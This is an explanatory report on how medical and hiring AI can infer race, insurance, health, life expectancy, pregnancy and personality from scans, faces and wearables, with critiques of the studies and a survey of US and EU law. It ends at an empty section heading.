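Models can also infer race without a scan. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, used only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen from patients in US intensive care. They matched patients of different groups by age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Their best-tuned model distinguished Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.74, Hispanic from Black patients with 0.74, and Hispanic from White patients with 0.67.

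Much of this signal came from errors in pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin and are affected by skin colour. The typical oximeter reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for White patients, while measurements from inside an artery gave 97.6% and 97.4%. Together with heart and breathing rates, oximeter readings predicted race with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.60 for the arterial measurements. A more accurate oximeter would therefore make race harder to infer, although better sensors usually reveal more about people.

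### Insurance from a normal X-ray

In the United States, a patient's type of insurance is related to income. Medicaid is public insurance for people with low incomes, and Medicare mainly covers people over 65. Jabbour and colleagues found that a network could identify Medicaid patients from chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.70. Predictions from age alone had the same AUROC, so the network may have done little more than estimate patients' ages.

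Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, tried to rule out this explanation. They kept only patients under 65 whose X-rays showed no abnormality, which left 36,255 images from a Boston hospital and 6,261 from Stanford. The best of three networks distinguished public from private insurance with an AUROC of 0.70 in Boston and 0.68 at Stanford. When the researchers assigned the insurance labels at random, performance fell to chance. A model given each patient's age group, race and sex reached only 0.59, and networks trained on White patients alone still reached 0.70 and 0.65. Blanking out any one ninth of the image barely changed performance, so the signal was spread across the chest.

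The researchers suggest that the network may detect the physical effects of stress, poor nutrition and limited health care. They argue that differences between hospitals cannot fully explain the results, because the strongest results came from a single hospital. This argument is weak because one hospital has many wards and machines, and the Boston collection also supplied nearly six times as many training images. The study mixed X-rays taken from the front with X-rays taken from the back, and hospitals often use the first kind for patients who are too ill to stand. It also sorted patients under 65 into only three age groups, and a network may be able to estimate age more precisely. The study shows that normal X-rays contain information about insurance, but it does not show that poverty has visible effects on the body.

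The concern is that software given only the image could make diagnoses that vary with race or insurance without anyone having chosen this. Deliberate misuse is less of a worry, because an AUROC of 0.70 would be of little use to someone who wanted to turn away poor patients, and a hospital usually already has both race and insurance on file.

### Encoding a characteristic and using it

In an image network, many layers convert the image into a long list of numbers, and a final layer weighs these numbers to produce a diagnosis. The network encodes race if someone could work out the patient's race from the list, and it uses race if this information changes the diagnosis. A network could encode race without using it, just as a tailor's list of customers' heights and weights contains information about their sex even if the tailor only uses it to cut trousers.

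Researchers test whether a network encodes race by freezing its early layers and training a new final layer to predict race. In an early version of their study, Gichoya and colleagues ran this test on disease-detection networks and took the positive result as a sign that such networks were likely to use race in their decisions. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), Glocker, Jones and colleagues ran the same test on networks that had never had an opportunity to learn about race, and showed why this conclusion doesn't follow.

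| Training of the early layers | AUROC for White, Asian and Black patients |
|---|---|
| Disease in X-rays of all patients | 0.78, 0.80, 0.78 |
| Disease in X-rays of White patients only | 0.77, 0.79, 0.79 |
| Objects in ordinary photographs | 0.77, 0.79, 0.78 |
| None (random settings) | 0.70, 0.75, 0.67 |

A network trained on ordinary photographs passes the test about as well as the disease detectors, even though it cannot have learned to diagnose Black patients differently. Success on the test comes mostly from the new final layer. A network that fails probably isn't using race, but passing is very weak evidence that it is.

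To test whether a model uses a characteristic such as race, researchers change something and see whether the diagnoses change too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, trained many versions of each model, some pushed to encode a characteristic strongly and others weakly. If the versions that encode it more strongly are also less fair, the characteristic is probably acting as a shortcut. For an enlarged heart, the gap in error rates between Black and White patients grew as the encoding of race became stronger, and some of the altered models were fairer than the original without being less accurate. For acne, a skin model encoded age strongly and missed more cases in older patients, but varying the encoding made no systematic difference, so something else was causing those misses.

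Another of their comparisons shows even more clearly that encoding an attribute differs from using it. They trained models to detect fluid around the lungs, some on data in which patients with fluid were about eleven years older than the rest, and others on balanced data. Among models that encoded age equally well, performance varied by about 47% per decade of age with the skewed data and by only 1.6% with the balanced data.

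Researchers can also delete a characteristic from the list of numbers and see whether diagnosis gets worse. If it does, the deletion may have removed a shortcut or real signs of disease. Glaucoma, for instance, changes the eye in some of the same ways as ageing, so deleting age could do either. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, distinguished the two by pairing ill and healthy patients of similar age and, where there were enough of them, the same sex. Age and sex then barely predict who is ill, so a shortcut no longer helps, while real signs of disease still do. Before matching, deleting age and sex lowered the AUROC by up to 0.09. After matching, no drop was large enough for the test to detect reliably, so Sharma classed them all as shortcuts. The experiments did not cover race.

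The evidence that models use race as a shortcut is mixed. Glocker and colleagues resampled their test patients so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. In the Stanford data, this seemed to remove the racial differences in how often the network wrongly classified patients as healthy. The network was still worse at finding fluid around the lungs in Black patients, but the researchers found no strong evidence that it used race to detect the fluid. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared many models and found that those that encoded race more strongly also had larger racial gaps in missed cases of fluid around the lungs (a correlation of 0.71). This suggests a shortcut through race, but whatever makes a model encode race could also widen the gap in some other way. Shortcuts through age and sex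 are well established, while the evidence for a shortcut through race is good for an enlarged heart but much weaker for other conditions.

Developers can weaken shortcuts during training. In their 2024 study, Yang and colleagues tested several methods that closed much of the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy when the patients came from the hospital that had supplied the training data. The benefit was unreliable at other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, the models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere.

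### One threshold for everybody

Groups can have different error rates even when a model ranks the patients in each group equally well. If one group's scores are all shifted slightly higher than another's, the AUROC within each group is the same, but a single cutoff flags a larger share of the higher-scoring group, both ill and healthy.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of nine publicly available image networks and 13 findings such as pneumonia. Each model had one threshold, set to catch 80% of positive images in a validation set. No model showed a statistically significant racial difference in AUROC at either of the two hospitals that recorded race, but false alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In the median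 Boston model, the group with the most false alarms had 12 more per 100 X-rays without the finding than the group with the fewest. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 4. At Stanford the difference was 6, and chance would produce about 3.

Fewer false alarms often came with more missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40, the models wrongly flagged a median of 13% of X-rays of Hispanic patients and 28% of X-rays of White patients. When the finding was present, they detected it in 50% of X-rays of Hispanic patients and 70% of X-rays of White patients.

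Insurance looked similar at first, with significant differences in false alarms within hospitals in 116 of the 117 models. When the researchers compared only patients in the same age band, 18 models still had significant differences. The study could have missed moderate racial differences in ranking, because the median difference in AUROC in Boston was 0.060 and a difference had to reach about 0.082 to count as significant.

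Retraining did little to narrow the gap in false alarms, which was about the same for networks trained on racially balanced images, networks trained on reports with demographic words removed, and even a network with random settings. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore suggest that developers examine each group's threshold before retraining the model, although they did not test this remedy. Lowering the threshold for young Hispanic patients in Boston would catch more disease among them but also cause more false alarms, and it would change nothing for White patients.

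Whether a different threshold for Hispanic patients would be an improvement depends on whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that predicted risk matches the actual rate of disease within each group. If they are, the same threshold is best for everyone, and Hispanic patients may have lower scores because fewer of them are ill. If Hispanic patients have lower scores than other patients at the same real risk, the software underestimates their risk and needs correcting. Error rates alone cannot distinguish these situations, so a hospital should compare predicted with actual rates of disease in each group before it moves a threshold. Equal error rates and equally reliable probabilities can also be conflicting goals. Among the models in the 2024 study that decide whether an X-ray is normal, those with more equal error rates tended to have probabilities that were less equally reliable across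 groups.

Separate thresholds would also make an unwritten rule explicit. The software would need each patient's race, from the record or the image, and would treat patients differently because of it. A ban on considering personal characteristics, like Germany's rule for cars, would forbid separate thresholds and leave the original difference in place. Setting thresholds by the direction of the X-ray avoids using race, and Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced a racial gap in missed disease. In their own data, though, 102 models still had significant racial differences in false alarms even among X-rays taken from the same direction.

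### What happens in hospitals

Missing a disease usually does more harm than a false alarm, because the patient may get no treatment. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared missed diagnoses by CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and radiologists' reports on them, with those by three radiologists on 666 X-rays from Stanford. The model diagnosed about as well as the radiologists or better, but its rate of missed disease differed more between demographic groups. On another set of images, it recognised Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while radiologists barely did better than chance at identifying race.

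The researchers think the model's encoding of race could explain its larger gaps, but Glocker and colleagues' objection applies here too. The comparison may also rest on very few Black patients. They make up about 5% of the Stanford collection, so if the test set had the same mix, roughly 36 of its 666 images would come from Black patients.

These studies all used stored scans and records, and most of the evidence on race comes from a few US hospitals. Gichoya and colleagues state that they did not establish any new racial disparities, and Chen and colleagues state that they did not show that insurance information biased a diagnosis. The models in the threshold study were simple classifiers built for research, with a cutoff that no clinic had chosen. The results show that withholding a patient's race from software does not guarantee that the software is neutral. They do not show how often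 patients get worse care as a result, because a radiologist who sees both the scan and the software's output might catch its mistakes or might defer to them. To find out, researchers would have to follow patients in hospitals that use the software and compare their treatment by group.

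## Health and life expectancy inferred from faces and wearable sensors

Researchers now deliberately train software to estimate people's health from photographs of their faces and pulse recordings from their smartwatches. Networks that analyse X-rays can pick up race and insurance status by accident, but few people outside hospitals have X-rays to analyse. Almost anyone can get a photograph of a face, and a smartwatch can record its wearer's pulse day and night. A doctor could use a health estimate to choose a treatment, but an insurer could also use it to follow the rule "if the applicant is ill, refuse".

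### How FaceAge estimates biological age

Doctors judge patients partly by how old they look. FaceAge, a system from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, gives a number for how old a person looks. Its developers call this number biological age, meaning how aged the person's body is rather than how long ago they were born.

Nobody can measure biological age directly, so a network can't be trained on known biological ages. *Decoding biological age from face photographs using deep learning* (Zalay, Bontempi and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses calendar age instead. One network finds the face in a photograph, and a second estimates the person's calendar age. The researchers trained the system on 56,304 people whom they presumed healthy, many of them actors and politicians, and checked it on another 2,547, for the usually quoted total of 58,851. They then gave it photographs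 of patients and used the difference between estimated and actual age to judge how fast each patient had aged. If it estimates 72 for a woman of 65, the seven extra years count as a sign that her body has aged faster than average.

This works only if the errors reflect health rather than, say, bad lighting. The age estimates were on average 0.35 years too high for the 2,547 check photographs and 4.79 years too high for cancer patients photographed before radiotherapy. Cancer explains only part of this difference. The median overestimate was 4.55 years for cancer patients, 3.86 for patients with a precancerous breast condition, and 1.95 for patients treated for benign conditions. Some of the remaining difference may come from comparing clinic photographs with pictures of celebrities.

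Current smokers also looked 2.8 years older for their age than other patients, while former smokers did not differ detectably from people who had never smoked. The genetic evidence is weaker. Among 22 genes linked to the ageing of cells, the researchers found an association with one, using a threshold that allows about one false finding in four.

The main test of FaceAge was whether it predicted survival among 6,196 cancer patients, 4,906 in the Netherlands and the rest at Harvard-affiliated hospitals. In a group of 717 patients with incurable cancer, each extra decade of FaceAge was associated with a 12% higher risk of dying at any given time (hazard ratio 1.12), after adjustment for other clinical factors. Calendar age was not significantly associated with survival in the same group.

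The researchers also replaced calendar age with FaceAge in an existing risk score for such patients. With the new score, median survival fell from 2.9 to 2.5 months in the highest-risk group and rose from 1.9 to 2.2 years in the lowest-risk group, so the groups were slightly better separated. This improvement came from the information in the face, because the score was otherwise unchanged.

### Doctors' predictions

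Ten people, eight of them doctors, predicted which of 100 patients with incurable cancer would be alive after six months. They first saw only a photograph, then also the patient's chart, and finally the output of a risk model that included FaceAge.

| Information used | AUROC for survival at six months |
|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.61 |
| Photograph and chart | 0.74 |
| Photograph, chart and risk model | 0.80 |
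| Risk model without a doctor | 0.81 |

Mass General Brigham's *AI Tool Uses Face Photos to Estimate Biological Age* describes the clinicians as only slightly better than a coin flip, even with clinical context. That description fits the 0.61 but understates the 0.74 in the preprint.

The improvement from 0.74 to 0.80 doesn't show how much FaceAge contributed, because the risk model also used the type of cancer, hospital admissions, earlier chemotherapy and other facts from the chart. A model with only those facts might have helped the doctors nearly as much. The doctors also didn't measurably improve on the model's own predictions.

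### More patients, and a second photograph

In *FaceAge as a biomarker for prognosis and treatment stratification*, Lee, Haugg and colleagues (2025) applied the system to 24,556 cancer patients aged 60 or over who had received radiotherapy. FaceAge was higher than calendar age in 65% of them. Patients who looked at least ten years older than they were had a 26% higher risk of death after adjustment, and those who looked at least five years younger had a 10% lower risk.

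Doctors had seen all these patients and may have treated them according to how they looked. If a frail-looking man of 70 gets gentler treatment and dies sooner as a result, his face predicts his death partly because his doctor reacted to it. Adjusting for whether doctors were aiming for a cure removes some of this effect, but probably not all.

In April 2026 the team published a study of 2,276 patients whom the hospital had photographed at two courses of radiotherapy. They divided the change in FaceAge by the time between the photographs to get a "face ageing rate". The median patient's FaceAge rose 40% faster than their actual age, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Tool that Estimates Biological Age from Face Photos*. The table combines median survival from Harvard Gazette's *Predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* with hazard ratios from The ASCO Post's *Tracking Biological Age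 Changes Gives Insights Into Cancer Prognosis*.

| Time between photographs | Survival, fastest face ageing | Survival, slowing face ageing | Adjusted hazard ratio for faster ageing (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 4.1 months | 6.5 months | 1.25 (1.03–1.51) |
| 1 to 2 years | 6.4 months | 12.5 months | 1.37 (1.00–1.86) |
| 2 to 4 years | 15.2 months | 36.5 months | 1.65 (1.22–2.22) |

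The survival figures look dramatic partly because they are not adjusted for the type of cancer, whereas the hazard ratios are. The patients were also an unusual group. According to the medical reference service epocrates, all of them had needed a second course of radiotherapy, most had cancer that had spread, and the median time between photographs was 286 days.

When two photographs are taken close together, a small error in the age estimated from either one has a large effect on the calculated rate of ageing. A patient whose estimate rises from 66 to 69 in 286 days is ageing at nearly four times the normal rate by this measure, yet three years is less than the typical error of a single estimate. This may be why the association was stronger when the photographs were further apart. The rate can be informative about groups of patients, but a one-year change in one person's face is a poor basis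 for a decision about that person.

### Why the next condition is cheaper to infer

The first FaceAge needed tens of thousands of photographs labelled with ages. Haugg, Lee and colleagues (2025) began training its successor, described in *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)*, on more than 40 million unlabelled faces. They hid patches of each photograph and trained a network to fill them in, which forces it to learn how the parts of a face fit together. They then trained two versions of this model further, one on about 750,000 faces of known age and the other on 34,389 photographs of cancer patients whose survival was known.

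The base model improved both the age model and the survival model. The age model was wrong by an average of 5.1 years on a public test set, compared with 6.9 years for a similar network trained from scratch. The survival model's C-index, the share of pairs of patients it puts in the right order of risk, was 0.72, compared with 0.66 without the base model. Random guessing would score 0.5.

Survival records are slow to collect, and the ones used here came from patients treated between 2008 and 2023. The unlabelled faces were already in a public dataset, and a team has to train the base model only once. Hugo Aerts, one of the project's leaders, told Harvard Gazette that researchers can return to the model that is good at telling age and adapt it to another task. The next condition then needs a much smaller set of labelled photographs.

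Base models for wearables work the same way. *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* (2026) used a model trained on 40 million hours of Fitbit data to reduce each person's record to 384 numbers. Earlier teams had used this kind of model to detect high blood pressure, anxiety and insulin resistance. *FemWear* (2026) trained only 239,236 parameters, the adjustable values in a network, to adapt an open base model to predict the onset of menstruation, cramps, mood and sleep. A company that keeps a numerical summary of a customer's data could later test it for another condition without collecting new data.

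The engineering is also becoming automatic. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SensorFM, a Google model trained on data from five million people and tested on 35 tasks, from heart disease to mental health. AI agents ran over 30,000 experiments to write and test the small programs that turn the model's output into a prediction for each condition. Labelled examples are still necessary, and a base model does not make every condition predictable. With simple predictors, SensorFM did better than demographic facts such as age and sex on 24 of the 30 tasks where the two were compared. On the other six, an insurer could have predicted just as well by asking people for those facts.

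### Pregnancy and illness from a watch

In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Apple researchers Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) found a much stronger signal for pregnancy than FaceAge provides for survival. They used records from about 162,000 volunteers with iPhones and Apple Watches. Their model takes a week of hourly data on 27 measures, including steps, walking speed, heart rate and breathing during sleep. It was trained to produce similar summaries for different weeks from the same person and different summaries for different people. The researchers then fitted simple models to these summaries for 57 tasks.

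They also combined the behaviour model with an earlier model of raw signals from the watch's optical pulse sensor. The table gives the AUROC for four conditions that change over time. The baseline uses the weekly average and variation of the 27 measures, plus age, sex and body-mass index.

| Condition | Baseline | Behaviour model | Pulse model | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 0.804 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.921 |
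| Diabetes | 0.737 | 0.765 | 0.829 | 0.828 |
| Respiratory infection | 0.632 | 0.749 | 0.730 | 0.763 |
| Injury | 0.608 | 0.680 | 0.673 | 0.688 |

Pregnancy changes both circulation and the way people move, which is probably why combining the models helped so much. The pulse signal alone was enough to infer diabetes.

An employer who acted on the pregnancy score would still make many mistakes. With an AUROC of 0.92, a cutoff might flag 84% of pregnant employees and 16% of the others. If 3% of the workforce were pregnant, only about one in seven flagged employees would be pregnant.

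The volunteers were mostly white men, and many of the health labels were self-reported in surveys. The researchers can't say how well the model would work with other devices. The participants' consent terms also prevented them from releasing it. By contrast, the trained FaceAge model is available to the public through the project's web page, AIM Program's *FaceAge*.

### One night of sleep

A night in a sleep laboratory produces far richer data than a watch, including brain waves, heart signals, muscle activity and breathing. *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues, 2026) describes Stanford's SleepFM, which was trained on more than 585,000 hours of such recordings from about 65,000 people. The model learned to match signals recorded at the same moment, so that its summary of a sleeper's breathing, for example, agreed with its summaries of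 the other signals.

The researchers then linked Stanford patients' recordings to their medical records and tried to predict 1,041 conditions that doctors first recorded more than a week after the sleep study. On 5,019 patients held back for testing, SleepFM reached a C-index of at least 0.75 for 130 of the conditions. It scored 0.85 for dementia, 0.84 for death from any cause, 0.80 for heart failure and 0.78 for stroke.

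Age and sex account for much of this. A model using only age, sex, race and body-mass index reached 0.79 for death, and SleepFM reached 0.84. SleepFM raised the average AUROC only from 0.73 to 0.76 across cancers, but from 0.62 to 0.72 across neurological conditions. Its AUROC of 0.90 for prostate cancer is less impressive than it sounds, because the model was given each patient's sex and only people with a prostate can get the disease.

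Most of the patients had gone to a clinic because of suspected sleep disorders or other medical problems, so the results may not hold for healthy people. Some may already have had the disease without a diagnosis. SleepFM also performed somewhat worse on patients recorded from 2020 onwards. For now, an insurer would find it hard to use SleepFM on applicants because each would have to spend a night wired to sensors. Thapa and colleagues expect that better wearable sleep technology could change this.

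### The same estimate in two rules

Doctors at Mass General Brigham suggest using FaceAge to adjust treatment. They might give more aggressive therapy to a biologically young patient than to a frailer one of the same calendar age. This could spare dying patients months of useless treatment.

The studies show that people who look older die sooner, but they do not yet show that using FaceAge to guide treatment would help patients. People who look older do not necessarily benefit less from treatment, and an old-looking patient might have the most to gain from aggressive therapy. To test whether FaceAge helps, researchers would have to compare patients whose doctors used it with patients whose doctors did not. Mass General Brigham's *FaceAge and the Next Frontier of Patient Care* reports that the team is launching clinical trials and stresses that the tool is not a stand-alone diagnostic.

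Life insurers need to know who is likely to die early, which the survival studies measure, rather than who benefits from treatment. American life insurers commonly raise prices in steps of 25% extra expected mortality, so the 26% found by Lee and colleagues would be worth about one step if it held for ordinary applicants. But that figure comes from cancer patients over 60, who are very different from a healthy applicant of 35. *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy*, a study of lung cancer patients, reports that the original model's usefulness is largely limited to people of 60 or older, and warns about the effects of sun exposure and cosmetic procedures.

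The newer models have their own problems. When Haugg and colleagues ranked patients by survival using only the gap between estimated and calendar age, the C-index was 0.57, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Their age model also judged the typical patient 1.1 years too old in Boston and 4.4 years too old in the Netherlands. The patients differed, but the cameras and lighting presumably did too, so an applicant could be charged more because of poor lighting.

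A doctor can check a surprising estimate by examining the patient, and has a reason to do so. An insurer that profits from its refusals even when some are mistaken has little reason to find out which ones. An American employer that pays for its workers' health care has a similar financial motive to turn people away.

Photographs also allow the rule to be applied without the applicant's cooperation. *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age*, a review, points out that face images require no medical test and can be taken whenever the opportunity arises. The photograph doesn't have to show the face from the front. Models trained on mugshots in *Improving Face Age Prediction by Using Multiple-Angle Photos* estimated age almost as accurately from the side.

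### What American law forbids

In the United States, the legal rules depend heavily on the kind of insurance. The Affordable Care Act bars most health insurers from refusing people or charging them more because they are ill, so inferring an illness from a photograph would not let them do either. No comparable federal rule covers life, disability or long-term care insurance. Companies selling these routinely ask about health, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) leaves them room to classify risks under state law.

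The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids health insurers, and employers with at least 15 workers, from discriminating on the basis of genetic tests or family medical history. It defines a genetic test as an analysis of DNA, RNA, chromosomes, proteins or metabolites that detects genotypes, mutations or chromosomal changes. Estimating health from a face or a pulse involves no such analysis. Haugg and colleagues cite software that recognises rare genetic syndromes from facial images. An employer could use this software to learn much the same thing as from a DNA test, but the Act probably would not apply, because its protection depends partly on how the employer obtained the information.

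The ADA gives employees better protection. Employers may not conduct medical examinations before making a job offer, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, treats any test that seeks information about a person's health as a medical examination. Running applicants' photographs through FaceAge would therefore probably be illegal at that stage. After a conditional offer, an employer may examine new staff if it examines everyone entering the same kind of job. The ADA also protects people whom an employer wrongly believes to have an impairment, for example because software made a mistake.

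The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) may not protect people who are rejected because of a predicted illness. In *Shell v. Burlington Northern Santa Fe Railway* (2019), a railway refused to hire a man with severe obesity because it feared that he would develop sleep apnoea, diabetes or heart disease. A federal appeals court ruled that the ADA's protection for people regarded as disabled did not cover him, because the railway feared a future impairment and did not believe he already had one. An employer who rejected someone over SleepFM's estimate of future heart failure could make the same argument. An employer who rejected applicants with high FaceAge scores could face an age discrimination claim even if it called the scores "biological age", because the rule would mostly exclude older applicants.

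Federal law forbids employers to fire an employee for being pregnant, however they learned of the pregnancy. A December 2024 EEOC fact sheet on wearables gives the example of an employer who infers from heart rate, fatigue or temperature that an employee is pregnant and then fires her.

### What European law forbids

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of data that reveal a person's health, whatever the source. An estimate of life expectancy made from an ordinary photograph is almost certainly health data, even though the photograph itself is not. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data cover facts that someone can deduce indirectly. The rules can apply even when the inference is uncertain. In 2024 the court applied them to orders for non-prescription medicines, although the buyer might have wanted the medicine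 for somebody else.

An insurer or employer needs a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, to use health data from faces or wearable sensors. Regulators doubt that job applicants can consent freely, because they may not be hired if they refuse. Insurance applicants can in theory refuse more easily, but an insurer might not offer them a policy without the data.

The GDPR controls what companies may do with personal data, but does not itself require them to insure people who are ill. EU equality law forbids disability discrimination at work, but the Court of Justice has distinguished disability, which involves a long-term limitation, from sickness in general. The law would probably not cover a predicted illness, as in the American railway case. Pregnant workers have strong protection against dismissal, and insurers may not charge women more because of the costs of pregnancy. The EU's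 AI Act permits AI systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, but classifies them as high-risk and imposes duties such as documentation and human oversight.

In France, for example, people applying for insurance on a home loan do not have to disclose a cancer if treatment ended at least five years ago and they have not relapsed. A face model might still detect lasting effects of the illness or therapy. The insurer could then charge a survivor more because of a cancer she has a legal right not to disclose, without ever learning that she had it.

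### Use by insurers and employers

There is little public evidence that companies act on such estimates. Zalay and colleagues warn that life, health and disability insurers could misuse survival estimates from faces to decide whom to insure, but they give no example of this happening. The studies of watches and sleep don't report any refusals of insurance either. The lack of reports is weak evidence that refusals don't happen, because an insurer has no reason to publish them and an applicant may never learn that software examined her photograph.

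Lapetus Solutions, an American start-up, has marketed software to life insurers that estimates life expectancy from a selfie. The life insurer John Hancock announced in 2018 that all its policies would include a programme that rewards customers for healthy behaviour, which they can record with a fitness tracker. The programme rewards exercise rather than refusing people whose pulse suggests disease. Customers choose whether to share their data, but those who decline pay more than those who get a discount for sharing it.

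The closest example from employment involved records instead of sensors. In 2016 the Wall Street Journal reported that Castlight Health, which employers hired to manage health benefits, was identifying women who might soon become pregnant. It looked for women who had stopped filling birth control prescriptions or had searched for fertility information in its app, and sent them advice about prenatal care. Employers received only the total number of women, but Castlight had to identify each woman to send her the advice, so only its data-sharing policy kept her name from her employer.

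## Personality scores from profile photographs in hiring

A personality score from a photograph is harder to test than a health estimate, which researchers can check against later illness or death. Usually the only thing to compare a personality score with is what people say about themselves. An employer could still score an applicant's LinkedIn photograph and use the result to follow the rule "if the applicant is careless, reject".

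In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) used AI to score personality from the LinkedIn photographs of about 96,000 MBA graduates. They report that the scores predict career outcomes about as well as race, attractiveness and educational background do.

### How the software scores a face

The scores cover the Big Five, the traits that psychologists most often measure with questionnaires. These are openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (organisation and responsibility), extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism (anxiety and unstable moods).

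Kachur, Osin and colleagues, a team with ties to two companies, developed the software and described it in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (2020). They recruited Russian-speaking volunteers through adverts on social networks. The final data covered 12,447 people who had answered a 75-item questionnaire and uploaded photographs. One neural network, trained on about two million other pictures, reduced each face to 128 numbers. A second network learned to predict the questionnaire scores from those numbers, separately for men and women.

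Kachur and colleagues then tested the software on 1,245 people who were not in its training data. The correlation between predicted and questionnaire scores ranged from 0.14 for women's openness to 0.36 for men's conscientiousness and averaged 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. At that average, the software can correctly pick which of two random people scores higher on a trait 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

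Suppose an employer rejected the fifth of men with the lowest photo scores for conscientiousness, the trait the software predicts best. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 36% of the rejected men would also be in the lowest fifth on the questionnaire, compared with 20% if the employer rejected men at random.

Guenzel and colleagues used a later version of the software, based on a sample of 128,453 people. None of the MBA graduates took a personality test, as Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* pointed out, so nobody knows how accurate their scores are. Among the Russian volunteers, men who described themselves as conscientious also tended to describe themselves as agreeable (a correlation of 0.41), but among the MBA men, the photo scores for these two traits were negatively correlated (−0.30). This may be because men with MBAs are unusual, or because the software is measuring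 something other than personality in their photographs.

### What the scores predicted

In a March 2025 draft, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues describe a sample of 70,593 men and 26,316 women who graduated from 110 leading US business schools between 2000 and 2023. The researchers weighted the five traits by how closely each was associated with an outcome such as pay, and used the weights to rank people from least to most "desirable". When the outcome is pay, a desirable personality is the combination of scores associated with higher pay in these data.

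The table compares the predicted pay gap between the top and bottom fifths with other pay gaps. The figures adjust for race, age, attractiveness, features of the photograph and business school, except that the last row uses the school's rank instead.

| Difference in pay in the first job after the MBA | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of photo scores over bottom fifth | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| White over Black graduates | 3.5% | 7.3% |
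| Asian over White graduates | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| One standard deviation more attractive | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| School ranked ten places higher | 5% | 5% |

The attractiveness row understates how strongly looks predict pay. On a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart. A difference in attractiveness that large would correspond to a pay difference of about 3.9% for men and 2.0% for women, so for men the photo scores predict pay hardly better than looks do.

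The row for schools has a similar problem, because ten places is a small step in a ranking of 110. Adding school rank to the model raised the share of variation in men's pay that it explained from 10.0% to 15.2%. The five photo scores alone explained 0.1% of the variation in school rank for men and 1.2% for women. Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the variation in careers remains unexplained, but argue that employers also rely on school rank despite its limited explanatory power.

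The scores predicted other outcomes too. Men in the top fifth had attended schools ranked 2.6 places higher, and women 6.6 places higher. Men with the most favourable scores for staying in a job kept their first one 20% longer, and women 37% longer. The results for pay growth over five years are less convincing. Higher conscientiousness scores went with faster raises for men but slower ones for women. The 2026 version adds that people tend to enter occupations that value the traits inferred from their photos, and earn more when those traits match the job.

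The salaries in the study are estimates that Revelio Labs, a data company, made from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The scores therefore predict what kind of job people get, but they can't show which of two similar colleagues earns more.

### Genes, grooming or prejudice

Guenzel and colleagues suggest three reasons why faces might reveal personality. Genes influence both faces and personality, and genetic differences account for an estimated 30% to 60% of the variation in the Big Five personality traits. Exposure to hormones such as testosterone, before and after birth, may also affect both the face and behaviour. Finally, people may develop the personality that others expect of them. For instance, adults with babyish faces strike others as warm and submissive, and often become more agreeable as a result.

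Each of these is possible, but the study does not test any of them. Two traits can both be heritable without one predicting the other. Hair colour and height both run in families, for example, but knowing that someone has red hair does not help you predict their height.

The software could also be responding to the photograph instead of the face. People choose how to pose, whether to wear makeup and which picture to post. Kachur and colleagues asked for neutral expressions and no makeup, but admit they cannot separate the effects of such choices from those of the face itself. Social class could also matter, since someone from a rich family may have better teeth and a better haircut, as well as contacts who help them find a well-paid job.

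Guenzel and colleagues controlled for blurriness, glasses, smiling, apparent age and signs of digital editing. For men, adding these controls and attractiveness cut the pay gap between the top and bottom fifths from about 11% to under 5%. More than half of the original gap was therefore associated with attractiveness and the other controlled features. The controls did not include head angle, hairstyle or makeup, which might account for some of the rest.

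The researchers also compared LinkedIn photographs of 273 people with pictures from their business schools' directories, taken eight years earlier on average. The scores were fairly similar, so they don't depend only on the lighting on a particular day. But the similarity could also reflect class or taste in haircuts, which can last eight years too. The gap also suggests that many LinkedIn pictures were taken well after people's first jobs, when they may already have been earning enough to pay for a photographer.

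Employers' prejudice is the most worrying explanation. People largely agree on first impressions of a face, but *The Effectiveness of Multi-Label Classification and Multi-Output Regression in Social Trait Recognition* cautions that this agreement does not make the impressions true of the person's character. If employers share a mistaken impression, it will affect who gets the good jobs.

### How a hiring rule repeats past treatment

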